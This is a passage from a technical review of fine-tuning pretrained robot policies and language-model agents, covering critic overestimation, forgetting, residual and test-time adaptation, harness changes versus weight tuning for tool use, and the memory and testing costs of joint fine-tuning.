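Suppose the arm picks up mugs by the handle, which works 90% of the time, and the critic correctly values this at 0.9. No recording shows a mug held by the rim, so the critic's value for that situation, $s'$, is arbitrary. Say it is 2. The arm tries the rim once and gets no immediate reward. The critic now moves its value for reaching towards the rim to

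$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') = 0 + 0.99 \times 2 = 1.98,$$

where $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Since 1.98 is more than 0.9, the arm switches to the rim and keeps failing until the critic has seen enough failures to correct itself. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, use an example of this kind to explain the drop.

Values that are too low can cause the same problem. If cautious training on recordings had given the handle grip a value of only 0.3, a rim grip that works half the time would look better as soon as the arm tried it. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to this kind of mismatch.

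Early updates can also erase useful behaviour for situations the agent hasn't reached yet. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated arm four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The pre-trained policy could do only the last two, and it forgot them while it was trained on the first two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. Similarly, if the second kitchen's cupboard has a latch, the arm could forget how to stack plates while it learns to open the door.

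The best remedy in this test was to add a penalty for departing from the pre-trained policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(s)\,\Vert\,\pi(s)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $B$ contains situations from pre-training. With this penalty, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

The penalty's effect depends on which situations it covers. If it covers whatever situations the agent currently visits, it also makes the agent copy $\pi_0$ where $\pi_0$ never worked. This version failed on the arm but worked best in the video game NetHack, where the pre-trained policy already imitated a capable player. There it helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

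### Practising without the initial drop

Wang and colleagues trained policies for simulated walking and running bodies on recordings, then let them practise with SAC, a standard algorithm that explores freely. On two of the three bodies, every policy's performance fell to a near-random level before recovering. More cautious algorithms largely avoided this drop but learned much more slowly.

The paper's own method, Automatic Jump Start, divides each attempt between two policies. A cautious policy acts first, then hands over to one that explores. At the start of training, the exploring policy controls only the last step, when a mistake can do little harm. The handover moves earlier only if the estimated performance of the two policies together remains good. Over nine pairings of body and dataset, the method's performance dropped only slightly more than the cautious algorithm's and improved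 about as much as SAC's. But these agents did not use a pre-trained encoder, and they practised in the same environment that their recordings came from, so the results show how to avoid the drop but not how to cope with distribution shift.

A builder can also freeze all the policy's weights and search for a better input. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) started from policies that had learned many behaviours, each selected by a list of numbers $z$. Adjusting only $z$ improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of attempts across 64 simulated tasks. One version, LoLA, had no initial drop in performance. It judges each $z$ by the actual rewards over a few steps and uses a frozen critic only to estimate later rewards. The method can only find a better behaviour among those the policy already has.

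### Updating the whole policy

If the agent needs behaviour it doesn't have, some of its weights must change or new ones must be added. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) showed early on in *FLaRe* that reinforcement learning could improve a large robot policy. They began with SPOC, a policy that had learned household tasks by behaviour cloning, and trained it further in simulated houses, rewarding it only for completing the task. They updated the whole policy network but kept the DINOv2 encoder frozen to help the policy transfer from simulation to real robots.

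| Task in unseen simulated houses | SPOC | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 14.0% | 66.9% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 70.4% |

On a real robot, the average success rate rose from 50% to 80.7% across 46 tasks, without any practice in the real world. The gains were largest on long tasks, where a policy has many chances to go wrong and needs to recover.

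Hu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than for training from scratch, removed the usual bonus for varied actions, learned only from fresh trials and gave the critic its own network. The training was so fragile that undoing any one of these choices cut success on the find-and-pick-up task to zero.

The need for a separate critic may depend on how much of the network can change. Liu and colleagues trained a single network with LoRA to serve as both policy and critic, and it worked as well as separate networks while using much less memory. With LoRA, the critic can alter only small added matrices, so it can probably do less damage to the features the policy depends on, though neither experiment tests this.

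### Updating only the late layers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained only about 7% of a navigation policy's weights. Their robot receives colour and depth images and the position of a goal, and plans a path by diffusion, a method of gradual correction similar to flow matching. They froze the encoder and the first 11 of the 16 layers that generate the path, and trained the last five layers and the policy head.

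During practice, the policy proposes 16 paths for each observation. A program draws each one on a map made from the current depth image and computes a reward $R_i$, which is higher for progress towards the goal and lower for collisions. Each path's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. If three paths earned 2, 4 and 6, their advantages would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training then makes the better paths more likely. The method needs no critic, so it avoids the drop caused by wrong value estimates. But it scores paths by what the depth camera captures at that moment, without driving along all of them.

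The researchers trained the policy in simulated homes and tested it in 11 others, with 101 tasks in each.

| Weights updated | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Last two layers | 57.3% |
| Last five layers and policy head | 58.7% |
| Whole model | 52.0% |

Updating the whole model did not improve average performance, and its results varied far more between random seeds. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of pre-trained features. But the whole-model version unfroze the encoder and the early path-generating layers together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sheng and colleagues also describe only one learning rate, which may have been too high for training every weight.

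On a real four-legged robot, the tuned policy completed 14 of 20 trials and the original policy completed 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The robot had not practiced in the real world, so the trials test how well practice in simulation carries over to a real robot, not how well the robot learns after deployment.

### Adding a small correction to a frozen policy

In residual reinforcement learning, the builder freezes the whole policy and trains a small new network whose output is added to each action:

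$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{res}}(s).$$

The factor $\lambda$ is often about 0.1, and the new network's outputs start near zero, so the agent at first behaves almost exactly as before. Training can't erase anything the original policy learned because that policy's weights never change.

Performance can still collapse, because the critic starts untrained while the policy is already competent. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by running the frozen policy for about 20,000 steps before training and recording the results. The critic then learned from these records alongside the new trials, which kept its estimates close to the policy's actual returns. Without the records, the agent never learned the hardest of three test tasks, inserting a peg into a hole.

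Because the corrections are small, the critic can also barely distinguish good ones from bad ones. If the frozen policy outputs 1.0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a correction between −1 and 1 moves the total only between 0.9 and 1.1. Layer normalisation, a standard technique for rescaling the signals inside a network, roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction. With both changes, the agent reached 90% success at peg insertion about six times faster than with the best earlier residual method.

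All eight main tasks were simulated, and only two used camera images. The design also suits some shifts better than others. A small correction could compensate for a slightly displaced camera. But if the frozen policy moves the gripper 2 cm per step towards the shelf's old position, a correction of at most 0.2 cm can't reverse that movement. If the new network relies on the frozen encoder's features, it can't recover information missing from them.

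### Practice on a real arm

*FORCE* is a rarer case, because the policy practised on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues used a Franka arm with two cameras and 50 demonstrations per task. Training has three stages:

1. The policy and a cautious critic learn from the demonstrations.
2. The arm tries the task, and the researchers add these attempts to the data and train the critic on the mixture. The critic can now judge the situations that this policy gets into.
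3. The arm practises. For a stored situation, the policy proposes several actions. If their average value beats that of the action the arm took, the policy learns from the better proposals, and otherwise from the stored action.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | *FORCE* before practice | *FORCE* after practice | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 35% | 45% | 90% | 40 min |
| Open a drawer | 35% | 55% | 100% | 20 min |
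| Insert a USB plug | 75% | 60% | 100% | 20 min |
| Pick up corn | 40% | 45% | 100% | 20 min |
| Stack a cube | 40% | 35% | 100% | 30 min |
| Clean a whiteboard | 45% | 50% | 100% | 40 min |
| Average | 45.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | |

Before practice, *FORCE* was hardly better than behaviour cloning, so nearly all the gain came from the arm's own trials. The arm also became faster, averaging 39 steps per task instead of 115.

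Behaviour cloning was the only baseline on the real arm, and it received no extra data to match *FORCE*'s practice time. In simulation, *FORCE* averaged 82.3% over six tasks, compared with 71.1% for the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method built on the same pre-trained policy. Without the second stage, performance in simulation fell as soon as practice began.

Ma and colleagues also found that the critic needs records of the policy's own behaviour, but in their experiments a separate stage of critic training was useless or harmful. The two results are compatible because their algorithm rewards varied actions, while the objective in *FORCE* does not. Their correction network initially produces almost no variation, so the reward for variation outweighed the task reward during the separate stage.

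*FORCE* tested each task in the set-up where the arm had practised, which leaves open how well practice prepares an arm for unseen shifts. The arm also still depended on an operator to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

### Does the encoder need to learn during practice?

These results show that an agent can improve a lot with a frozen encoder, at least if the features already suit the task. *π_RL* (2025) offers the closest test of the pre-trained model's role, comparing a frozen vision-language model with one trained using LoRA while the action part is trained on the agent's own trials. The two versions learned at a similar pace, but only after the LoRA version's learning rate was cut to a fifth and its number of updates was halved. Training more of the model therefore made learning harder to stabilise without a visible benefit. The comparison treats the vision-language model as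 a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vision encoder.

A builder can let the encoder learn from demonstrations first, then freeze it for later training. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) starts with a VLA whose encoder was updated during earlier robot training, in the expectation that its features would locate objects better. It then freezes the encoder, tunes the VLA on data from its own robot, and continues with reinforcement learning. Freezing the encoder also keeps its features consistent with a separate model that predicts the results of actions. The paper only hypothesizes that the earlier encoder training helps, but this fits the experiments in which frozen encoders worked much better after training on robot movements.

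### Adapting without rewards

A deployed robot arm often has no one to tell it whether it succeeded. In test-time training, an agent adapts during use by solving a self-supervised task, where the answers come from the data itself. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Sun and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 as a way to adapt models to new conditions using unlabelled test data.

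Suppose the dish-sorting arm's encoder has also learned to predict how far someone has rotated an image. In the second kitchen, a program can rotate each new image itself, so it knows the answer and can update the encoder to predict better. Let $g_{\text{self}}$ be the gradient of the loss on this task and $g_{\text{action}}$ the gradient of the loss on the arm's actions, which nobody can measure on site. A small update of size $\eta$ changes the action loss to approximately

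$$L_{\text{action}} - \eta\; g_{\text{self}}\cdot g_{\text{action}}.$$

The update improves the actions if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they point in opposing directions, the arm gets better at judging rotations and worse at putting away mugs. The self-supervised loss does not measure that decline.

Recent robot methods often update something smaller than the encoder. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder and policy frozen and adjusts only prompts, short lists of trainable numbers that the policy receives as extra input. Even this can lower the success rate when tasks share a prompt, because an adjustment that helps one task can hurt another. In a diagnostic test on four SimplerEnv tasks, the policy succeeded 64.1% of the time without adaptation, 63.3% with one prompt adapted on all four tasks, and 66.1% with a separate prompt for each task.

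An agent that adapts while it works affects the evidence it learns from, because changing its prompts changes how it moves and what images it sees. *VANE* therefore tests each update on a copy while the arm keeps running on the old prompts. Both versions predict features of the next images. The new prompts replace the old ones only if they predict the most relevant parts better, do no worse on the whole image and do better in most of the comparisons. This raised average success by 3.2 points over ordinary test-time training with the same kind of policy. On a second robot, however, the benefit depended on the task, and better image prediction is only indirect evidence of better actions.

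A critic from earlier training can replace the missing reward instead. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes TEMPO, which updates a walking robot's policy to increase the value predicted by a frozen critic. The critic may be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, the same weakness that causes the initial drop in reinforcement learning, and without rewards the robot can't detect the error. TEMPO therefore discourages overconfident predictions and concentrates its updates on situations to which the critic assigns low value. On a real four-legged robot with a weight added to its lower leg, the adapted policy outperformed the original.

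## Do language-model agents need new weights when their environment changes?

VANE adapts a robot by changing its prompts but not its weights. Builders of language-model agents often do the same, except that their prompts are ordinary text. These agents use software to search databases, fill in web forms or edit code. If a tool is renamed, the builder can put the new name in the prompt. Fine-tuning becomes worth considering when the model doesn't follow such instructions or lacks a skill the task requires. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make the model worse at following new instructions.

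### The parts of a software agent

In a software agent, the language model does the work of a robot's encoder and most of its policy. It reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a tool call, such as a search for flights on a certain date. The rest of the agent, called the harness, includes the prompt, the tools, the memory of earlier steps, and the code that checks and runs each call.

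Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, keep the model frozen and adapt what surrounds it. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's fixed weights, $p$ the prompt, $h$ the rest of the harness and $\psi$ the weights of an optional small controller outside the model. The builder then solves

$$\max_{p,\,h,\,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta_0, p, h, \psi)\big],$$

where $R$ scores the agent's work, within fixed cost limits and fixed rules about what counts as acceptable.

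A robot with a frozen encoder still needs a trained policy head to turn the encoder's features into movements. A language model already writes tool calls, so the builder can omit the policy head and adapt the agent without training anything. Sometimes full fine-tuning isn't possible anyway, because many companies sell access to a model without letting customers change all its weights. *RLPE* (2026) describes a form of training that works even then, in which one language model learns to write prompts for another that the user may only be able to query.

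### Four kinds of shift

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that software agents face the same problem as robots trained in simulation. They define the gap as an agent's score in its training environment minus its score on the same measure in real use, and sort its causes into four groups.

| Gap | For a robot | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
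| Observation | A noisy or badly calibrated camera | A request in another language |
| Action | Movements carried out late or imprecisely | A second tool with the same name |
| Transition | Objects that respond differently from simulated ones | A tool that times out or returns half its data |
| Reward | A simulated score that omits part of the real goal | A tool that works but costs more than another |

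One change to an environment can cause several kinds of distribution shift. For example, a website redesign changes what the agent sees, and perhaps also which buttons it can press and what they do.

Agents can make many more errors when requests are not in English. In results the paper cites, switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a value in the user's language where the software expected English. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause, because all five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had presumably seen far less Igbo in training. A translation step in the harness might fix many of these errors.

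*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four gaps with 22 kinds of change, each based on a documented failure. Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and confusing extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Tool errors lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading details about a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones did not consistently lose less accuracy. The observation changes included only rewording and typos, so their small effect doesn't contradict the language results.

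### Repairing calls and renaming tools

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested how much the harness can repair by itself. The researchers renamed parameters, added outdated examples to tool descriptions and put similar tools next to the right one. A program then checked each call by Qwen3.5-9B against the current tool descriptions. If the call was invalid, the program listed the errors and let the model try again. The table compares this method with simpler ways of retrying on two benchmarks.

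| Response to the changed tools | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Specific errors and the tool's description | 81.3% | 79.5% |

In the main runs, the repair fixed 19 of the 22 failures that the changes caused on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on BFCL, without breaking any correct calls. It used about a third more tokens on DICE-BENCH and almost half more on BFCL. It can't catch a valid call with the wrong content, such as a wrong date in the correct format. On DICE-BENCH, 22 of the agent's 85 wrong calls passed the check.

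The researchers designed these changes themselves, then compared them with 11 real changes that Notion and Stripe had announced. Six of the real changes matched directly and three were close. The other two were larger restructurings that the repair was not designed to handle.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not compare the repair with fine-tuning. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, made a more direct comparison by renaming tools to suit the model. Small models often call a plausible tool that doesn't exist, apparently because they expect a different name. The method shows the model a tool's description and asks for 32 possible names. Each name $s_i$ gets the score

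$$\phi(s_i) = \#\{\,j \ne i : d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\,\},$$

which counts the other suggestions that resemble it. Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits between two names and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. If that is 20 characters, names up to four edits apart count as similar. The name with the highest score replaces the original, and the harness keeps a table linking the two. A tool called "Figlet", for example, became "ascii_converter".

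The researchers compared renaming with supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 or 5,000 examples from MetaTool. RoTBench contains other tools, so it tests whether the fine-tuning also helps with tools that weren't in the training examples.

| Change | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, user scenarios | MetaTool, no suitable tool | MetaTool, several tools | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
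| None | 65.2% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 79.8% | 58.1% |
| Tools renamed | 72.7% | 75.9% | 67.2% | 89.9% | 68.6% |
| Model tuned, 2,500 examples | 71.2% | 77.6% | 57.1% | 82.8% | 61.0% |
| Model tuned, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 80.3% | 58.1% | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| Tuned on 2,500 examples and tools renamed | 72.7% | 80.8% | 57.1% | 89.9% | 65.7% |

Renaming did better than tuning on three of the four MetaTool tests, and tuning did better on the fourth, user scenarios. On RoTBench, renaming alone did best, and doubling the tuning data did not help. RoTBench has only 105 cases, so the difference between 68.6% and 65.7% is three answers. Lee and colleagues found smaller average gains for larger models, which invent tool names less often.

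### Harness or weights: seven enterprise tasks

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, compared the two approaches on longer jobs, such as auditing a payroll, approving budgets and managing a website. Their agent used Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters. To adapt the harness, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyzed the agent's failures and proposed changes to the prompt, tools and code, and only changes that improved results were kept. To adapt the weights, the researchers used LoRA to tune the agent on Gemini's complete successful runs, mixed with some of the agent's own.

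| Harness | Weights | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 29.2% |
| Original | Tuned on complete expert runs | 35.5% |
| Adapted | Original | 78.0% |
| Adapted | Tuned on complete expert runs | 63.1% |
| Adapted | Tuned on runs with one corrected step | 79.7% |

Changing the harness added 49 points and tuning added 6, partly because the original harness lacked things no weight update could supply. In the website task, the agent had no structured way to submit its answer. Success rose from zero to 43.3% after the search added a tool for submitting answers and notes on the site's conventions.

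With the adapted harness, copying the expert lowered success on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points. It also lowered success on the one task that the researchers repeated with another model, Gemma 4. Yet Gemini succeeded in 93.6% of attempts with this harness, so the examples came from an agent that used it well.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the tuned model had copied the expert's way of planning without the ability to carry it out. In one payroll audit, the original model computed the answer, checked it once and finished in 14 to 20 steps. The tuned model also found the right answer, but then opened the same view 29 times and never submitted the answer. Planning problems rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failures.

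This probably explains only part of the loss. The failure shares and average success rates together imply that planning failures rose from about 0.2% to 5% of all attempts, an increase equal to roughly a third of the 15-point drop. Failures due to missing knowledge fell slightly as a share of failures but rose from about 10% to 16% of all attempts. These figures are rough because the tasks may have contributed different numbers of attempts and a language model assigned the labels.

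Tuning on corrected runs avoided the damage. An automated process found the step where one of the agent's own attempts went wrong, and the expert rewrote only that step. Tuning on about 400 such corrections and some successful runs left planning problems at 1.8% of failures. But the gain over the adapted harness alone was only 1.7 points, which three runs per setting are too few to confirm. The experiment gives a good reason to avoid copying complete expert runs after adapting a harness, but little evidence that this agent needed new weights.

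### Harness changes can fail too

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* cites the enterprise result as a reason to repair only the part of a run that failed. It also collects evidence that changes to the harness need careful testing. In one experiment across five domains, an agent scored 65.8% with its original harness and 56.1% when the researchers accepted the winning edit without further checks. When they added a check that weighed new failures against new successes, it scored 66.5%, only 0.7 points above the original.

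In another experiment, researchers reran an agent on difficult coding tasks, both with a changed harness and with no changes. The median share of tasks that switched between success and failure was 13% in both cases. A builder who sees a few failures become successes after an edit should therefore rerun the old version too.

The paper's tests diagnose problems but do not show that its full procedure works. In one test, usage limits interrupted 132 of 171 attempts at a set of online shopping tasks, and such interruptions can't show whether the model needs tuning. In another test, on 100 user requests, each of two models solved cases that the other missed, so replacing a model can lose abilities even if average performance improves.

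### When instructions are not enough

The enterprise experiment also shows that a model given an instruction doesn't always use it. The adapted prompt explained how to do certain calculations, but the untuned model used this explanation in only 30.8% of attempts. Tuning on expert runs raised this to 76.1%, even though overall success fell.

Other agents lack a skill that the prompt cannot supply. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as heating a mug. Untuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters almost never completed tasks with two objects, even with detailed help from the harness. The more capable GPT-5 Mini completed 61% of them with the most detailed harness. A builder using a small model may therefore need to tune it unless they can switch to a stronger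 one.

With reinforcement learning and the most detailed harness, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 86.9% across all tasks. Kim and colleagues then renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five. For example, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools, but the success rate fell to 69.6%.

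Agents trained with less help from the harness coped much worse. One that had seen only short tool descriptions succeeded in 2.7% of tasks after the change, compared with 13.5% for the same model without tuning. Others invented commands such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which existed in neither version. An agent trained with a list of the currently usable tools at every step still lost 45 points. The most robust agent also had fuller descriptions and a reminder of what it was carrying, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

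Adding the detailed harness only after training recovered little of its benefit. In one case, success was 22.5 points lower than when the agent trained with it. But the lists of usable tools came from the simulator, and a real application may not provide them. The environment also answered wrong commands with only "Invalid tool format". The more specific feedback that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used might have helped some of these agents recover without further training.

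### Training on changed tools

Tuning can instead make an agent more robust if the training examples include changes and errors. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B on map searches and calculations, then tested it under four changes: a familiar tool's description forbade its use, a tool's reply redirected the agent to another tool, two tools had to run in the opposite order, or a necessary tool failed with no replacement. The first three columns show the change in accuracy in points.

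| Supervised tuning | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Correct refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Clean examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| 30% altered examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The model tuned on clean examples often treated an error message or a redirection as a normal result and carried on. Reinforcement learning made agents better at following redirections, but these agents failed badly when the order of the tools changed.

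Training on altered examples repaired most of the damage, but mainly for the kinds of change the examples contained. Training with fatal errors alone raised correct refusals to 99.2% but left a 36.5-point loss under redirection. Training with redirections and similar feedback reduced that loss to 3.2 points but left refusals at 1.7%. Some of the benefit transferred to other kinds of change. Rewording the tools' names and descriptions in training also reduced the loss caused by reversed order to 10.6 points.

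Zhou and colleagues tested transfer more strictly with a 3-billion-parameter model. They used domain randomization, a robotics technique that varies training conditions so that real ones are less likely to be unfamiliar. Their altered training examples included misleading tool details but no tool errors, so only the last column below tests an unseen shift.

| Tuning | Unchanged tasks | Misleading details | Tool errors |
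|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, clean examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

The supervised model almost never recovered from an error, although it did about as well as the untuned model on unchanged tasks. Training on altered examples raised accuracy after tool errors by 9 points over clean reinforcement learning, but by only 4 points over no tuning. Much of the apparent transfer therefore only restored accuracy that clean reinforcement learning had reduced. Ordinary code can also retry a call after a timeout, so this failure is a weak reason to change the weights.

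### How far the robot results carry over

The strongest argument for tuning a robot's encoder is that no policy head can recover information the encoder discards. Of the arguments for tuning, this one applies least to language-model agents, because a new tool's name and description reach the model as text, without first passing through a separate encoder that could lose them. When the agent still calls the old tool, the failure is more like that of a policy head that depends on the wrong features.

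Agents that read screenshots are an exception because their image encoder could miss a small icon on a redesigned page. The experiments on tools and harnesses don't test this, so they can't show whether such an agent needs its encoder tuned.

The warning about narrow tuning data carries over better to software agents. In both robots and software agents, tuning can improve performance in familiar conditions but worsen it under an unseen shift. It can also weaken a language model's refusals and other safety behaviour. The cause may be different in software agents, however, because none of these experiments measured whether tuning had distorted the model's internal features, as Kumar and colleagues did for image classifiers.

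Agents in both fields also benefit from learning from their own mistakes. The lane-keeping model improved after training on situations it had steered itself into, and the enterprise agent kept its way of planning when the expert corrected the agent's own attempts. But the robot's vision encoder stayed frozen while its later layers learned. A language model has no clear boundary between perceiving and acting, so a builder can't use the robot experiments to decide which of its layers to freeze.

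## What does joint fine-tuning cost in computing, testing and security?

Training every weight of a large robot model takes several times as much memory as training a small part of it. After training, other tasks can no longer share the tuned model, earlier test results no longer apply to it, and its safety behaviour may have weakened. Joint fine-tuning also lets corrupted training data affect more of the agent. Its effect on attacks that exploit a shared encoder is largely unknown.

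### Memory and training time

A standard optimiser stores four numbers for every weight it trains: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes per number, each trainable weight takes 16 bytes, compared with at most four for a frozen weight. Training 7.2 billion weights therefore takes about 115 GB of memory before the model processes any images.

*OpenVLA* (2024) measured the practical effect in a version of the model with one vision encoder instead of two. Each success rate comes from 33 trials on a real robot arm.

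| Weights trained | Number | GPU memory | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,188 million | 163.3 GB | 69.7% |
| All except the vision encoder | 6,760 million | 156.2 GB | 47.0% |
| Vision encoder, word embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 64.0 GB | 62.1% |
| Word embeddings and last layer | 465 million | 51.4 GB | 30.3% |
| LoRA matrices in every layer | 98 million | 59.7 GB | 68.2% |

Freezing only the vision encoder saved 4% of the memory, because the encoder holds just 6% of the weights. The language model uses most of the memory, so a builder can adapt what the robot extracts from images with fairly little memory by training the encoder and leaving most of the language model frozen. That version scored 62.1%, and with so few trials its gap to full tuning could be due to chance.

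Full tuning took 40 to 120 card-hours per task (eight A100 graphics cards for 5 to 15 hours), while LoRA took 10 to 15 (one card). A later measurement suggests that LoRA accounts for only part of this reduction. In *Focusing on What Matters* (2025), OpenVLA processed 225 training samples per second with LoRA and 157 with full tuning, both on eight H100 cards. LoRA used more memory per card (68.0 GiB on average, against 57.6) because the full-tuning software split the model across the cards more efficiently.

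π0.5, released in 2025, is a better guide to current practice. Physical Intelligence, the company that built it, lists more than 22.5 GB for tuning its models with LoRA and more than 70 GB for full tuning. RoboTwin, a simulation platform for two-armed robots, lists more than 46 GB and 100 GB. The estimates probably assume different settings, but both put full tuning out of reach of a consumer card. The researchers behind *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE* (2026) trained only π0.5's policy head because full tuning did not fit in 24 GB.

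Training fewer weights doesn't always save time. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, fine-tuned π0.5 in two ways on one A100, keeping the vision-language model frozen in both. One version trained all 693 million weights of the policy head, and the other trained 2.7 million LoRA weights inside it. Both took about 6.3 seconds per step, or 10.5 hours for 6,000 steps. Either way, every step still has to run the images through the whole frozen model.

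On a real arm that had to put a ball in a basket, training the policy head succeeded in 130 of 200 trials, while LoRA succeeded in 4 of 110. Cowling had added LoRA matrices to only a few parts of the policy head, whereas the OpenVLA experiment added them to every layer, so the failure is a reason for caution about very small LoRA set-ups. In language models, LoRA usually comes close to full tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% of the weights. That figure is based on loss on held-out text, a much easier test than controlling an arm.

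How much freezing reduces performance also depends on the model. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) tuned several VLAs on LIBERO with the vision-language model either trainable or frozen, and tested each saved version in 400 simulated trials. On the long tasks, freezing lowered π0.5's best success rate from 98% to 47% and π0's from 85% to 30%. For three recent versions of GR00T, NVIDIA's robot model, freezing changed the best success rate by at most 6 percentage points on both the long tasks and a set of shorter ones.

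Chand and Villa Floran link this to pre-training, in which GR00T's policy head learned to work with a largely frozen vision-language model, while π0.5's policy head and vision-language model learned together. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models also differ in data, architecture and size, and the tests used familiar conditions.

The standard recipe in NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.6 Fine-Tuning* trains the policy head and the layers that connect it to the rest of the model. Updating the vision or language part is optional and takes more memory. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, used LoRA for π0.5, froze GR00T N1.6's vision encoder and language model, and trained all of SmolVLA, which has only 450 million weights.

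### When tasks stop sharing a model

A robot with a frozen model can keep one copy in memory and add a small policy head for each task. If the builder fully tunes the model for each task, the robot needs a complete copy per task. OpenVLA takes up 15 GB when loaded, so ten tuned copies would need 150 GB. Ten sets of the LoRA matrices in the table would add only about 2 GB to one shared copy, at two bytes per weight. The ratio can be even larger on disk. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026), each new task for a language model took about 18 MB with LoRA and 3 GB with full tuning.

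This saves storage only if the builder keeps the LoRA matrices separate, because merging them into the original weights produces a full copy of the model for each task.

Joint fine-tuning also makes stored features useless. A frozen encoder has to process $N$ training images only once, at a total cost of $Nc$ if one image costs $c$. Joint training has to process them again in each of $E$ passes, and computing the gradients costs roughly twice as much as computing the features. The total is about

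$$3ENc,$$

or 24 times as much for eight passes. Random crops and colour changes reduce the advantage of freezing, because each altered image needs its own features.

The same problem appears when the robot is running. Suppose the dish-sorting arm also has a module that detects people near the sink, and the arm's policy and the detector share a frozen encoder. If the builder tunes the encoder for stacking plates, the detector receives features it never trained on. The builder can retrain the detector on the new features, or run the old encoder alongside the new one and process every image twice.

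Tuning one model on all the tasks together saves the memory that the extra copies would use. But every later update can then change the arm's behaviour on every task, so the builder has more to test.

### What to test again

Test results apply to a particular set of weights running in a particular system, so NVIDIA advises developers to test fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.7 with data from their own use case. It recommends testing both the separate parts and the whole system.

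Even a change that barely affects a model's outputs can affect the robot. *OpenVLA* tested a model with its weights stored in 8 bits each instead of 16, without further training. Accuracy on recorded data stayed about the same, but success on a real arm fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, a drop that only a closed-loop test could have revealed. The 8-bit model ran more slowly, issuing only 1.2 commands per second, while the demonstrations used five. With 4 bits, the model ran faster and succeeded 71.9% of the time.

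A minimal test plan compares the old and new versions on four sets of closed-loop trials:

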